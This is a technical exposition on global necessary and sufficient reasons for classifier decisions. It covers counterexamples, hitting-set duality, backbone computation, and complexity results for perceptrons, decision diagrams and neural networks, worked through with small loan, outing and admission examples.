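When no informative literal is necessary, the strongest necessary condition is the one with no literals, written ⊤. Loan rejection is such a case. Any literal that is not always true or always false holds for exactly half of all instances, so each informative literal covers eight applicants, too few to include all thirteen that the bank rejects. For the same reason, no class that contains more than half of the feature space has an informative necessary condition in this language.

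The earlier limit on two-class classifiers therefore also applies to this language. Both classes can have an informative necessary condition only if the classifier tests only a single literal, but that literal can now be a comparison. For example, a classifier that tests whether two features are equal has no core literals for either class, but "v1 = v2" is necessary for one class and "v1 ≠ v2" is necessary for the other.

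Calautti and colleagues allow a class that the classifier never assigns. Every condition is vacuously necessary for such a class, so the strongest necessary condition is any contradiction, such as "1 = 0", which no instance satisfies.

A contradiction such as "1 = 0" is never necessary for a class that has an instance, because that instance would have to satisfy it. Checking whether the contradiction is necessary therefore means checking whether the classifier ever assigns the class. Calautti and colleagues use this case to prove that necessity is hard to check for neural networks.

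## Conditions with alternatives and their link to sufficient reasons

Comparing two features strengthened the necessary condition for a loan. Comparisons can't help with the outing classifier, because a temperature never equals an activity. Its mountain and cinema classes also have no core literal, but both still have informative necessary conditions if conditions can include alternatives.

### Several values for one feature

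Every mountain instance satisfies

temperature ∈ {mild, freezing} and activity ∈ {climbing, skiing},

where ∈ means "is one of". Four instances satisfy this condition: the two mountain instances, and x5 (freezing, climbing) and x9 (mild, skiing), which belong to the cinema. The condition rules out the other five. The cinema has a weaker condition, "temperature ∈ {mild, freezing}", because all three activities occur in that class.

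The strongest condition of this kind is easy to find for any class by listing, for each feature, the values that occur in the class. A set of values is necessary exactly when it includes all of them, so this list is the smallest necessary set. If only one value occurs, it gives a core literal, and if every value occurs, the feature adds no constraint. For yes/no features, value sets therefore add nothing beyond core literals, since a set with both values rules nothing out. Denial by the college therefore still has no informative condition.

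Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use literals that allow a set of values. In their example, a classifier classifies a patient as susceptible to a disease when she is at least 55 and overweight, with blood type A. Only some of the six ways to change both her weight and her blood type reverse the decision. Ji and Darwiche therefore give a more precise condition, "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". Only two combinations violate it, normal weight with blood type O and underweight with blood type O, and both reverse the decision.

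This condition explains the classifier's decision about one patient, whose age stays fixed. It need not hold for every patient the classifier judges susceptible. Similarly, a mild temperature was necessary for x2 but not for the mountain class. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) also widens single values into sets to explain one decision at a time.

### Counterexamples and what their negations require

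The value sets for the mountain let in x5 and x9, and no smaller set for either feature would be necessary. Excluding these two instances takes a condition whose alternatives involve different features. The counterexamples of Ignatiev and colleagues provide such conditions. A counterexample to a class is a set of literals that no instance of the class contains, and that loses this property if any literal is removed. The mountain has four:

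- {hot}
- {reading}
- {freezing, climbing}
- {mild, skiing}

Negating a counterexample gives a necessary condition. For example, no mountain instance is both freezing and climbing, so every mountain instance has a temperature other than freezing or an activity other than climbing. Negating {hot} and {reading} gives the value sets above, and negating the two pairs rules out x5 and x9. Together, the four negations describe the mountain class exactly.

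A disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or". Logicians call it an *implicate* of a class if every instance of the class satisfies it, and a *prime implicate* if no stronger disjunction is also an implicate. The conflict between short and strong conditions does not arise for disjunctions, because removing an alternative makes the condition both shorter and stronger. The smallest counterexamples therefore give the strongest disjunctions.

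Whether an implicate is prime also depends on the literals allowed. "Not freezing or not climbing" is the negation of a counterexample, but the stronger statement "mild or skiing" is also true of both mountain instances. In the language of Ji and Darwiche, only the stronger statement is prime. The difference disappears with yes/no features, because "not 0" means "1".

The 2019 definition needs adjusting when there are more than two classes. Read literally, it requires a counterexample to force one particular other class, but the proofs by Ignatiev and colleagues only require the result to be some other class. Reading leads to the beach on hot days and to the cinema otherwise, so {reading} counts as a counterexample only under the wider definition, which the rest of this section uses.

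Amgoud and Cooper define a *global sufficient reason against* a class as any set of literals that excludes the class, whether or not it is minimal. For the mountain they list nine: {hot}, {reading} and all seven instances outside the class. Two of the instances, x5 and x9, are the pairs in the list of counterexamples. The other five are redundant because they contain "hot" or "reading". The counterexamples are the minimal reasons against the class.

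Amgoud and Cooper find necessary reasons more compact than sufficient ones, partly because the beach has one necessary reason and eight sufficient reasons against it. But only two of the eight, {mild} and {freezing}, are minimal, which affects the comparison. Negating both gives "hot", the necessary reason. In general, a literal is core to a class exactly when every other value of its feature is a counterexample by itself.

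Every class has at least one counterexample, because a classifier uses at least two classes. We can start with any instance outside the class and remove literals for as long as the rest still excludes the class. So allowing "or" between features guarantees an informative necessary condition, even for denial by the college. The counterexamples to denial combine a passed exam with an earlier application, with work experience, or with good grades. Their negations give three requirements:

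- The applicant failed the exam or is applying for the first time.
- The applicant failed the exam or has no work experience.
- The applicant failed the exam or lacks good grades.

An applicant who violates any of the three is admitted. No single feature value offers such a guarantee.

### How counterexamples determine sufficient reasons

A global sufficient reason *for* a class guarantees that class. The "absolute explanations" of Ignatiev and colleagues are the minimal sufficient reasons made of plain literals, which logicians call *prime implicants*. With two classes, a sufficient reason against one class is also a sufficient reason for the other, so the counterexamples to approval are the absolute explanations of rejection. This no longer holds with three or more classes, since "reading" excludes the mountain without guaranteeing either of the other two classes.

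Two sets of literals *break* each other if they give some feature different values. Every absolute explanation of a class breaks every counterexample of that class. Otherwise, a single instance could contain both sets, and it would have to be both inside and outside the class.

The converse lets us compute one list from the other. Suppose a set E, with at most one literal per feature, breaks every counterexample but does not guarantee the class. Then some instance outside the class contains E. That instance also contains a counterexample C, so E and C cannot disagree on any feature, which contradicts the assumption that E breaks C. The absolute explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that break every counterexample. The same proof works with the two lists swapped.

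This is a form of *hitting-set duality*. A hitting set shares at least one element with each set in a collection. With yes/no features, a set breaks {v3 = 0, v4 = 1} when it contains v3 = 1 or v4 = 0, so it hits the reversed set {v3 = 1, v4 = 0}. Ignatiev and colleagues trace the idea to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

The loan classifier, which approves applicants A, B and C, has five counterexamples to approval.

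| Counterexample | Necessary condition for approval |
|---|---|
| {v1 = 0} | stable employment |
| {v3 = 0, v4 = 1} | existing debt or poor credit history |
| {v3 = 1, v4 = 0} | no debt or good credit history |
| {v2 = 0, v3 = 0} | high income or existing debt |
| {v2 = 0, v4 = 0} | high income or good credit history |

An explanation must contain v1 = 1 to break {v1 = 0}. It must also give v3 and v4 the same value to break both sets that concern only those features. If both are 1, they also break the last two counterexamples, and the explanation is {v1 = 1, v3 = 1, v4 = 1}. If both are 0, only v2 = 1 can break the last two, and the explanation is {v1 = 1, v2 = 1, v3 = 0, v4 = 0}. These are the only two absolute explanations of approval.

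"High income or existing debt" is an odd requirement for a loan, but it holds because the bank approves applicants without debt only if they have a poor credit history and a high income. An applicant with a low income, no debt and a poor credit history would meet the requirement by taking on debt, but the bank would still reject the application.

The duality can also show that a list of counterexamples is incomplete. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. If the animal has gills, the answer is no. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, the answer is yes. If it has few teeth, the answer is no for length 4 and yes for lengths 3 and 5. The absolute explanations for "not a dolphin" are {gills} and {few teeth, length 4}. The paper lists two counterexamples, {no gills, many teeth} and {no gills, length 3}.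 The list should also include {no gills, length 5}, because it breaks both explanations too.

Because of the omission, someone who worked backwards from the two listed counterexamples would wrongly obtain {few teeth, length 5} as a further sufficient reason for "not a dolphin". The classifier labels such an animal "dolphin" if it has no gills. A partial list of counterexamples can therefore give false sufficient conditions, although the necessary conditions it gives are still true.

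Ignatiev and colleagues tested the duality on neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits. For an image of a five, they let each pixel in a 20-pixel patch be black or white and kept all the others fixed. They found 20 explanations for "five", each consisting of one black pixel, and a single counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. This follows from the duality, since only an all-white patch breaks all 20 explanations. The resulting necessary condition, "at least one of the 20 pixels is black", rules out one of 1,048,576 possible patches. It also depends on the fixed pixels, so it does not establish a requirement for fives in general.

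### Exactness and length

Joining the negated counterexamples with "and" always gives an exact description of the class. Every instance of the class satisfies all the negations because it contains no counterexample, while any other instance contains at least one counterexample and so violates at least one negation.

Only A, B and C meet all five conditions for the loan. One rejected applicant also meets "v1 = 1 and v3 = v4", the strongest condition in the language of Calautti and colleagues. "High income or good credit history" excludes this applicant, who has neither. This condition also makes "high income or existing debt" redundant, because the other conditions require v3 and v4 to be equal.

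The drawback of such descriptions is their length. Suppose a committee of 21 passes a proposal when at least 11 members vote for it. Any 11 opponents form a counterexample, and no smaller group does. There are 352,716 such groups, so an exact description in this form needs 352,716 disjunctions with 11 alternatives each. The rule is short in English because English can express counting, which a language limited to feature values, "and" and "or" can't do directly.

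Length was also why Calautti and colleagues excluded a general "or", which would allow conditions as long as a list of all the instances in a class. They expected computational difficulties too. As a compromise, they allowed comparisons such as "v3 = v4", which combines two of the disjunctions in the loan table into one short literal.

Their objection is valid for the worst case, but an exact description does not have to list every instance. Suppose a permit requires at least one document from each of 15 pairs. With a yes/no feature for each document, more than 14 million instances receive the permit, and fifteen disjunctions, one for each pair, describe them all. There are 2^15 = 32,768 absolute explanations, because each chooses one document from every pair. One side of the duality can therefore be much smaller than the other.

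Another compromise would be to limit counterexamples to one or two literals. Thirty yes/no features give only 1,800 consistent sets of that size, so the list can't grow exponentially. The restricted language still includes every comparison, because an equality or inequality between two yes/no features is a pair of two-part disjunctions. It also keeps a unique strongest condition, since "and" can still join any two necessary conditions. The restricted list is complete for the loan but empty for the committee, where two opponents can't block a proposal by themselves.

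No language gives every classifier a short exact description. There are 2^(2^n) ways to divide the instances of n yes/no features between two classes, so most of these divisions need roughly 2^n bits to describe, which is about a billion bits for thirty features. A trained model's parameters are also an exact description and may be much smaller, but few people could read them.

### Approximating a class from outside and inside

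Calautti and colleagues describe necessary conditions as over-approximations of a class and sufficient conditions as under-approximations. For the three approved loan applicants, the closest over-approximation in their language covers four instances and the closest under-approximation covers two. If the language had an unrestricted "or", both approximations could equal the class, and the strongest necessary condition would also be the weakest sufficient one.

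If conditions cannot use "or", a class still has only one strongest necessary condition, but it can have several maximal sufficient ones, as loan approval does. In the committee of 21, the strongest necessary conjunction is empty, because no member's vote is required and no two members have to vote alike or differently. But any 11 votes in favour guarantee success, and no conjunction weaker than those 11 votes does. The class therefore has at least 352,716 maximal sufficient conditions.

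An absolute explanation may not be maximal once conditions can compare features. For example, the explanation {v1 = 1, v2 = 1, v3 = 0, v4 = 0} covers only applicant A. Replacing its last two literals with "v3 = v4" gives a condition that still guarantees approval and also covers C. The 2019 notion minimises the set of plain literals, whereas the 2026 notion uses a richer language and maximises the set of instances covered.

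Calautti and colleagues contrast their 2026 results with a "commonly assumed duality" between necessary and sufficient reasons, because sufficiency is harder to check than necessity for some models. This does not contradict the 2019 theorem, which connects conjunctions that guarantee a class with conjunctions that exclude it. Negating the excluding conjunctions produces disjunctions. The theorem gives no reason to expect necessary and sufficient *conjunctions* for the same class to be equally easy to check or equally numerous.

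## Computing necessary reasons from a model

A literal is necessary for a class exactly when no instance of the class violates it. To test "v1 = 1" on the loan classifier, we look for an approved applicant without stable employment. Showing that there is none can require checking every instance, which is easy for sixteen applicants but impractical for a model with thirty features. Faster methods use the model's internal structure, such as its branches or weights, so they aren't available to someone who sees only its outputs.

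By comparison, there are few literals to test. With n yes/no features, 2n literals fix a feature's value and n(n − 1) compare two features, for a total of n² + n. That is 20 for the loan classifier and 930 for a classifier with thirty features. A conjunction of literals is necessary exactly when each of its literals is, so it needs no separate method.

### Adding necessary literals one at a time

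In their January 2025 preprint, Calautti and colleagues describe a greedy procedure that builds the strongest necessary condition:

1. Start with the empty condition.
2. Find a literal that is necessary for the class and that the condition does not yet imply, and add it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such literal is left.

The greedy condition implies every necessary literal, so by Calautti and colleagues' lemma on minimality it is a strongest condition. In the published version, they instead test every literal and take the conjunction of the necessary ones. Both conditions hold for the same instances, but the greedy one is shorter. For five features that must all be equal, it needs four equalities, while the published version lists all ten pairwise ones.

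We can check whether a condition implies a literal without using the classifier. We draw a point for each feature and one for the value 0, then link two points as "equal" or "different" when a literal in the condition makes them so. For example, "v1 = 1" links v1 to 0 as "different". The condition "v1 = v2 and v2 ≠ v3" implies "v1 ≠ v3" because the path from v1 to v3 contains one "different" link. Calautti and colleagues use a similar graph to prove that the check needs very little memory.

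If the class has at least one instance, each added literal halves the number of instances that satisfy the condition. That number can't fall below one, so the condition never contains more than n literals, even though the procedure may test n² + n. If the procedure stops early, the condition found so far is still necessary, though perhaps not the strongest.

### Starting from a member of the class

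Core literals that fix a value can be found more quickly by starting from any instance of the class. That instance contains all of them, so only its n literals need testing. Each failed test produces another instance of the class, which rules out every remaining literal that the new instance lacks.

In the college example, we can start with Greg. A search for an admitted applicant without a pass finds nobody, so the pass is core. A search for an admitted first-time applicant might find Susan. She shares only the pass with Greg, so we can rule out his other three literals at once.

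The same elimination works for literals that compare features. Loan applicant A has the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and satisfies ten of the twenty literals. Applicant B, with (1, 0, 1, 1), rules out six of the ten, leaving "v1 = 1", "v3 = v4", "v2 ≠ v3" and "v2 ≠ v4". Applicant C, with (1, 1, 1, 1), rules out the last two. One more search finds no approved applicant who violates "v1 = 1" or "v3 = v4", so both are necessary for approval.

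Once we have a first member, this method takes at most n + 1 searches. The condition starts with the n literals that the first member satisfies. Each new member removes at least one of them, which can happen at most n times, and a final search confirms whatever is left. With 30 features, this means at most 31 searches instead of 930. The drawback is that elimination can't safely stop early, because a later member might have ruled out some of the remaining literals.

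Elimination is closely related to finding the *backbone* of a formula, a standard problem in logic. The backbone is the set of literals that are true in every assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. If the formula encodes the condition that the model gives an instance the class c, the part of its backbone that concerns the features is Core(c). SAT solvers carry out the searches. These programs either find an assignment that satisfies a given formula or prove that there is none.

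*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) gives the basic method. For each variable, a solver checks whether the formula can hold with the variable true and whether it can hold with the variable false. If only one value is possible, that value is in the backbone. The number of solver calls grows in proportion to the number of variables. According to *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014), practical algorithms often start from one satisfying assignment, as the college example starts from Greg.

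In *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems*, Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues (2026) compare five backbone algorithms. They test them on 2,371 formulas, the largest with 186,059 variables. Each formula describes which options of a program, such as the Linux kernel, can be switched on together. An option that every valid configuration includes is a "core feature", and one that no valid configuration includes is "dead". If the formula is treated as a classifier, "on" for a core feature and "off" for a dead one are core literals of the class "valid". For formulas with up to 1,000 variables, they recommend testing literals one by one and using each new solution to discard others. For larger formulas they recommend testing literals in groups, although nobody can yet predict the best group size for a given formula.

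Configuration tools also use backbones to work out what follows from a user's choice, by adding the choice to the formula and computing the backbone again. The same step gives the requirements for part of a class. If we add "v2 = 0" to the formula for loan approval, only applicant B is left, so an applicant with a low income needs stable employment, a good credit history and existing debt, which is not necessary for approval in general.

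A backbone tool can also find necessary comparisons between features. For each pair of features, we add a variable that is true exactly when the two are equal. If the variable is always true, the equality is necessary, and if it is always false, the inequality is necessary. This adds 435 variables for thirty features.

### Decision trees and decision diagrams

Some models have a structure that makes a solver unnecessary. A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf with a class. A tree for the loan classifier could test employment, then credit history, then debt. It would test income only for applicants with stable employment, no debt and a poor credit history. Two paths lead to approval:

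| Path to approval | Stable employment (v1) | High income (v2) | Existing debt (v3) | Good credit history (v4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | no test | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A literal is necessary if every path to the class guarantees it. Both paths have v1 = 1, so "v1 = 1" is necessary. The first path sets v3 and v4 to 1 and the second sets them to 0, so both guarantee "v3 = v4". "v2 = 1" is not necessary because the first path does not test income and so includes applicant B, whose income is low. Calautti and colleagues check whether a path guarantees a literal by putting the path's values into the literal and seeing whether the result is always true. For the second path, "v3 = v4" becomes "0 = 0", which is always true.

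Their definition does not let a path test the same feature twice. If a tree has paths that do, some of them may contain contradictory tests. The algorithm must skip those contradictory paths, because no instance follows them and they could make a necessary literal appear unnecessary.

A *binary decision diagram* also tests one feature at a time, but its branches can merge again, which saves space. Suppose a classifier tests whether an even number of thirty features have the value 1. Its diagram needs only 59 test nodes, because it only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd. But more than 500 million paths (2^29) lead to each class. Comparing all of them is impractical, so the algorithm looks for a single path that violates the literal.

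To test "v1 = 1", we delete the branches for value 1 from every node that tests feature 1. If a path from the start to the class remains, it describes an instance with v1 = 0, so the literal is not necessary. Testing the comparison "v3 = v4" takes two searches, one for an instance with v3 = 0 and v4 = 1 and one for an instance with v3 = 1 and v4 = 0. These tests rely on the rule against testing a feature twice, which ensures that every path matches at least one instance.

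### Perceptrons

A *perceptron* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and assigns class 1 if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, −1 and 1 and the threshold is 4:

3·v1 + 2·v2 − v3 + v4 ≥ 4.

The highest possible score is 6, with v1 = 1, v2 = 1, v3 = 0 and v4 = 1. The threshold is 4, so this instance can lose up to 2 points and stay in the class. Changing v1 to 0 lowers the score by 3, so no instance with v1 = 0 reaches the threshold. Changing v2 lowers the score by 2, which still meets the threshold, and changing v3 or v4 lowers it by only 1. The only core literal is therefore "v1 = 1".

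In general, a feature has a core literal for class 1 exactly when the absolute value of its weight is greater than this slack. What is necessary therefore depends on the threshold as well as the weights. With a threshold of 3, the slack is 3 and nothing is necessary. With a threshold of 5, the slack is 1, and both "v1 = 1" and "v2 = 1" are necessary. A user who knew only that feature 1 has the largest weight could not tell whether "v1 = 1" is necessary.

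The same calculation works for scorecards that assign points to each feature value. We find the highest possible total, then replace one value with that feature's next-highest-scoring value. If the total falls below the threshold, the original value is necessary.

Calautti and colleagues also test comparisons this way. An instance violates "v1 = v2" when v2 = 1 − v1, so they substitute 1 − v1 for v2 and find the highest possible score. In the example, that score is 4, with v1 = 1 and v2 = 0, so "v1 = v2" is not necessary.

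For perceptrons, however, comparisons never add anything to the core literals. Suppose "v1 = v2" were necessary for class 1 although neither feature had a fixed value in the class. The class would then contain an instance x with both features at 1 and an instance y with both at 0. Swapping their values of feature 1 produces two instances in which features 1 and 2 differ, and leaves the sum of the two scores unchanged. Since both original scores were at least 4, at least one of the new scores is too. The instance with that score belongs to the class but violates "v1 = v2", which contradicts the assumption.

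The argument works for any weights and threshold, for either class, and for inequalities too. It is a version of the well-known result that a perceptron can't compute whether two features agree, because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). So the strongest necessary condition for a perceptron is always a list of core literals, which can be found by comparing each of the n weights with the slack. No perceptron can therefore reproduce the loan classifier, for which "v3 = v4" is necessary although no particular value of v3 or v4 is.

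### Multilayer networks

A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network that passes its input through several layers of such units. It can compute "v3 = v4", in which case a debt raises the score of an applicant with a good credit history and lowers the score of one with a poor history. Choosing the best value for each feature separately then no longer gives the highest score, so the calculation with the slack fails.

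A SAT solver can search for an exception to a literal. Its input formula encodes how each unit of the network computes its output, and requires that the network outputs class c and that the instance violates the literal. If the solver finds a solution, its feature values describe an exception, which a single run of the network can confirm. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the literal is necessary for c.

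### How hard the checks are

Calautti and colleagues prove that, for perceptrons and decision trees, checking whether a condition is necessary is in the complexity class L. Checking whether a necessary condition is the strongest is also in L. A problem is in L if a program can solve it with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the input.

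For decision diagrams, both checks are *NL-complete*. NL allows the same small amount of memory as L but lets the program guess, and a problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. A typical NL-complete problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph with one-way links. A program can guess the path one step at a time, storing only its current position and, for a diagram, the literal. All problems in L and NL can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of the input's size, so these checks are practical for large models.

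To show that diagrams can't be easier than this, Calautti and colleagues turn a graph into a diagram in which a literal is necessary exactly when no path takes a certain first step and reaches a certain target. The construction in the preprint needs a small repair because every end point of the graph leads to the class, so a path to the wrong end point can also violate the literal. The proof works if only the target leads to the class.

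For multilayer networks, checking necessity is *co-NP-complete*. In co-NP, every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, though a "yes" answer may not. Here, the proof of a "no" is one input that the network assigns to the class even though it lacks the feature value. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and finding one would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

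The hardness proof uses a result by Barceló and colleagues that any logical formula can be converted into a network of similar size. Calautti and colleagues then ask whether the impossible condition "1 = 0" is necessary for class 1, which is true only if no input satisfies the formula and the class is empty. The problem is also hard when the class is not empty. We can add a feature z and build a network that assigns class 1 when z = 1 or the formula is true. This class always has instances, and "z = 1" is necessary for it exactly when no input satisfies the formula.

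Checking whether a condition is the strongest necessary one is *DP-complete* for networks. A DP problem combines an NP question, where every "yes" has a short proof, with a co-NP question, where every "no" has one. The co-NP question here is whether the condition is necessary, which requires ruling out all exceptions. The NP question is whether all other literals are unnecessary, which requires finding an exception to each one.

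Unless P = NP, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a particular network may be easy. The preprint calls an approach based on SAT solvers "somehow, mandatory", which is too strong, because the theorem gives no reason to prefer one kind of search over another. The published version omits the phrase.

### Results for logical formulas

Amgoud and Cooper study models given as logical formulas over n yes/no features. Their results also cover sufficient reasons *against* a class and explanations of single decisions. The table shows how hard it is to check a proposed reason and to find one.

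| Type of reason | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary: literals that the class requires | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Local necessary: a part of the instance whose change always changes the class | O(n) | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient: literals that exclude the class | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Local sufficient, sceptical: values new to the instance that exclude the class everywhere | co-NP-complete | O(n) |
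| Local sufficient, credulous: new values that change the class of this instance | O(n) | NP-hard |

O(n) means that the time grows in proportion to the number of features, counting each evaluation of the formula as one step. *NP-hard* means at least as hard as every problem in NP. All four NP-hard rows need at most n calls to a SAT solver. For global necessary reasons, the elimination method meets this bound because the user supplies the first member of the class and each of its n literals needs at most one search.

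Local necessary reasons are easy to check when every feature is yes/no. Each feature then has only one other value, so changing a given part of an instance produces exactly one new instance, and the check takes one evaluation of the classifier. If features can have more values, the change may produce many new instances, and the check becomes co-NP-complete.

The O(n) entry for finding a sceptical reason has a similar explanation. The largest set of new values reverses every feature of the instance. If any smaller set excludes the class, this one does too, so only this set needs testing.

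In the theorem, Amgoud and Cooper also give O(n) for checking that a change to an instance involves a minimal set of features, which looks wrong too. Their definition requires that changing only some of those features never alters the class. If the proposed change reverses all n features, the check has to cover every instance except the original and its opposite. For an arbitrary formula, this is as hard as proving that nothing satisfies it.

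### Why sufficient reasons can be harder

In 2026, Calautti and colleagues studied conditions that guarantee a class, using the same language of equalities and inequalities. The table compares these sufficient conditions with necessary ones. A sufficient condition is "widest" if no other sufficient condition covers all the same instances and more.

| Model | Is it necessary? | Is it the strongest? | Is it sufficient? | Is it the widest? |
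|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | in L | in L | in L | in co-NP |
| Decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Multilayer network | co-NP-complete | DP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The largest difference is in the row for decision diagrams. To disprove necessity, we look for an instance of the class that violates the condition, and violating one literal is enough. A literal concerns at most two features, so the search has to store little. To disprove sufficiency, we look for an instance outside the class that satisfies every literal. If the condition requires ten pairs of features to be equal, the search may have to store ten values until it reaches the other feature of each pair.

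The hardness proof by Calautti and colleagues depends on such equalities. It takes a formula in which variables may occur several times and replaces each occurrence with a separate copy. A small diagram can represent the new formula because it never has to test a copy twice. The condition then requires all copies of the same variable to be equal, which restores the original formula. For example, "x and not x" can never be true, but "x₁ and not x₂" is true when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The condition "x₁ = x₂" rules out that case, so the new formula is always false under it. In general, the condition guarantees class 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the original formula.

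Without comparisons, both checks on a diagram would be easy. To test whether a condition is sufficient, we could delete all branches that disagree with its fixed values and see whether a path to another class remains. To test whether a sufficient condition is the widest, we could leave out one literal at a time and repeat the first test. Calautti and colleagues describe the difference between necessary and sufficient reasons on diagrams as a "dramatic jump in complexity". The jump comes from combining sufficiency with comparisons, not from sufficiency alone.

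Sufficiency is easy to check for decision trees, even with comparisons, though the 2026 study does not include them. Each leaf has only one path, so we can take every leaf of another class and add the values on its path to the condition. The condition is sufficient if this produces a contradiction for every such leaf.

Checking whether a sufficient condition is the widest can be even harder, because the lemma that reduces strength to single literals has no counterpart here. A rival condition may differ in many literals. Confirming that a condition is the widest requires showing that for *every* wider condition there *exists* an instance outside the class that the wider condition covers. Problems with this "for every, there exists" form make up the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists generally believe is larger than both NP and co-NP.

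If "widest" means covering the largest *number* of instances, the exact difficulty of the check is still open for diagrams and networks, but for perceptrons the check is in L. In the example with the threshold of 4, the lowest possible score is −1, so a condition must add 5 points to guarantee class 1. Fixing the features with the largest weights first gives "v1 = 1 and v2 = 1", which adds exactly 5 and covers four instances. Class 1 contains five instances, and its strongest necessary condition, "v1 = 1", covers eight.

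### From algorithms to software

The papers on global necessary reasons contain proofs and procedures but no programs or running times. Calautti and colleagues say the natural next step is to develop algorithms for particular types of classifier and run experiments with them. In 2026, Calautti and colleagues also left practical algorithms for sufficient reasons to future work. They plan to use SAT solvers or SMT solvers (which handle arithmetic as well as logic). In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues computed counterexamples for neural networks, but with all except 20 pixels of an image fixed.

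For perceptrons and trees, a program would need little more than the calculations above. For other models, existing backbone tools could do much of the computation once someone has translated the classifier into a formula. These tools include MiniBones, by Janota and colleagues, and IPASIR-Bones, which Cambelo and colleagues wrote for their comparison.

We don't know how fast these tools would be on neural networks. About 98% of the clauses (the "or" statements that make up a formula) in the software formulas that Cambelo and colleagues tested have at most two literals, compared with 39% in the solver-competition formulas that earlier studies used. Those earlier studies disagreed about which algorithm is fastest, and none of the formulas in the 2026 comparison came from a classifier. The most useful measurement would be how long a solver takes to confirm that a literal is necessary, because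 it then has to rule out every exception instead of stopping at the first one it finds.

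## Data samples, impossible inputs and near-necessary conditions

Someone who can only run a model, or only has a record of its past decisions, cannot use the exact methods and sees only some members of a class. The natural estimate of the core literals is then the literals that all those members share.

### What a sample can and cannot show

Suppose the available cinema outings are x3 (freezing, reading) and x5 (freezing, climbing). They share "temperature = freezing", so freezing weather looks necessary for the cinema. But x8 (mild, reading) is also a cinema outing, and all three outings have no literal in common.

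The intersection of the sampled members contains every true core literal, because a literal that every member of the class contains is also in every sampled member. It may also contain false ones, which further members can rule out. A literal missing from the intersection cannot be core, since at least one sampled member lacks it. Adding members to the sample can remove literals from the intersection but never add them.

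Estimated conditions are therefore too strong, never too weak. The condition "freezing", for example, excludes half of the cinema outings. Comparisons between features have the same problem. In the loan example, someone who had seen only applicants A and B would conclude that "v2 ≠ v3" is necessary.

This guarantee about the direction of error holds only if the classes come from the model itself. Suppose a college trains a model on past admissions, including an applicant who was admitted despite failing the exam. Counting that applicant in the model's class Admit would remove "passed exam" from the list, even if the model denies everyone who failed. If historical outcomes are used instead of the model's outputs, the list can be too short as well as too long.

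### How much evidence a clean sample provides

For the cinema, a few random draws are enough to expose the false literals, because each has many exceptions. If each draw picks one of the four cinema outings with equal probability, the chance that k draws all share some literal is 3/2^k − 2/4^k, which is 62.5% for two draws, 9% for five and 0.3% for ten.

Rare exceptions are harder to find. If a fraction p of the class lacks a literal, the chance that n independent draws from the class all contain it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if 300 independent draws all contain the literal, we can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the class lacks it. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

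The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. If 300 approved applicants all have stable jobs, but so does everyone else who applied to that bank, the sample contains no evidence of how the model treats people without stable jobs. Checking whether any sampled input, in any class, lacks the literal would reveal this problem.

A low rate can also leave many exceptions. If the draws are uniform over a class of a million instances, a rate just under 1% allows almost ten thousand exceptions. A solver that proves a literal is necessary shows that there are none.

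The 1% bound applies to one literal chosen in advance. Thirty yes/no features have sixty literals that fix a value, and someone who reports whichever ones survive has in effect tested all sixty. Dividing the 5% error allowance among them raises the bound for 300 draws to about 2.3%, and getting back to 1% takes about 700 draws. Finding members of a rare class also takes many model runs, about 30,000 for 300 members if the model assigns the class to one input in a hundred.

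Someone who can run the model can also look for exceptions by changing one feature of a known member of the class. Changing x3 from freezing to mild gives x8, and a single run on x8 shows that "freezing" is not necessary. But this search can miss exceptions. Every single-feature change to x2 (mild, climbing) leads out of the mountain class, so a search from x2 never reaches x4 (freezing, skiing), the instance that shows that neither of x2's literals is core.

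### Sufficient reasons behave differently

Amgoud and Ben-Naim studied sampling in 2022, but their result concerns sufficient reasons. Their explainer takes a sample with at least one instance from each class and returns the minimal sets of literals that, within the sample, occur only in the class being explained. They present it as an abstraction of Anchors and LIME, two tools for explaining single decisions.

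They prove that this explainer satisfies Success, Non-Triviality, Irreducibility and Feasibility, and violates their other six axioms, including Coherence, which prevents contradictory explanations. Suppose the sample contains x1 (hot, climbing), x2 (mild, climbing) and x3 (freezing, reading), one outing from each class. "Mild" then seems to guarantee the mountain and "reading" seems to guarantee the cinema, so a mild day with a friend who likes reading should lead to both.

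The theorem needs two qualifications. It is worded to cover every sample, but Coherence holds when the sample contains the whole feature space. Minimal sufficient reasons violate Coreness even when they are computed from the full feature space, so sampling does not cause that violation.

The sample-based explainer for sufficient reasons violates both Coreness and Completeness, which requires every core literal to appear. For necessary reasons, an explainer that returns the literals shared by the sampled members of a class satisfies Completeness but can violate Coreness, since some of those literals may not be necessary for the class.

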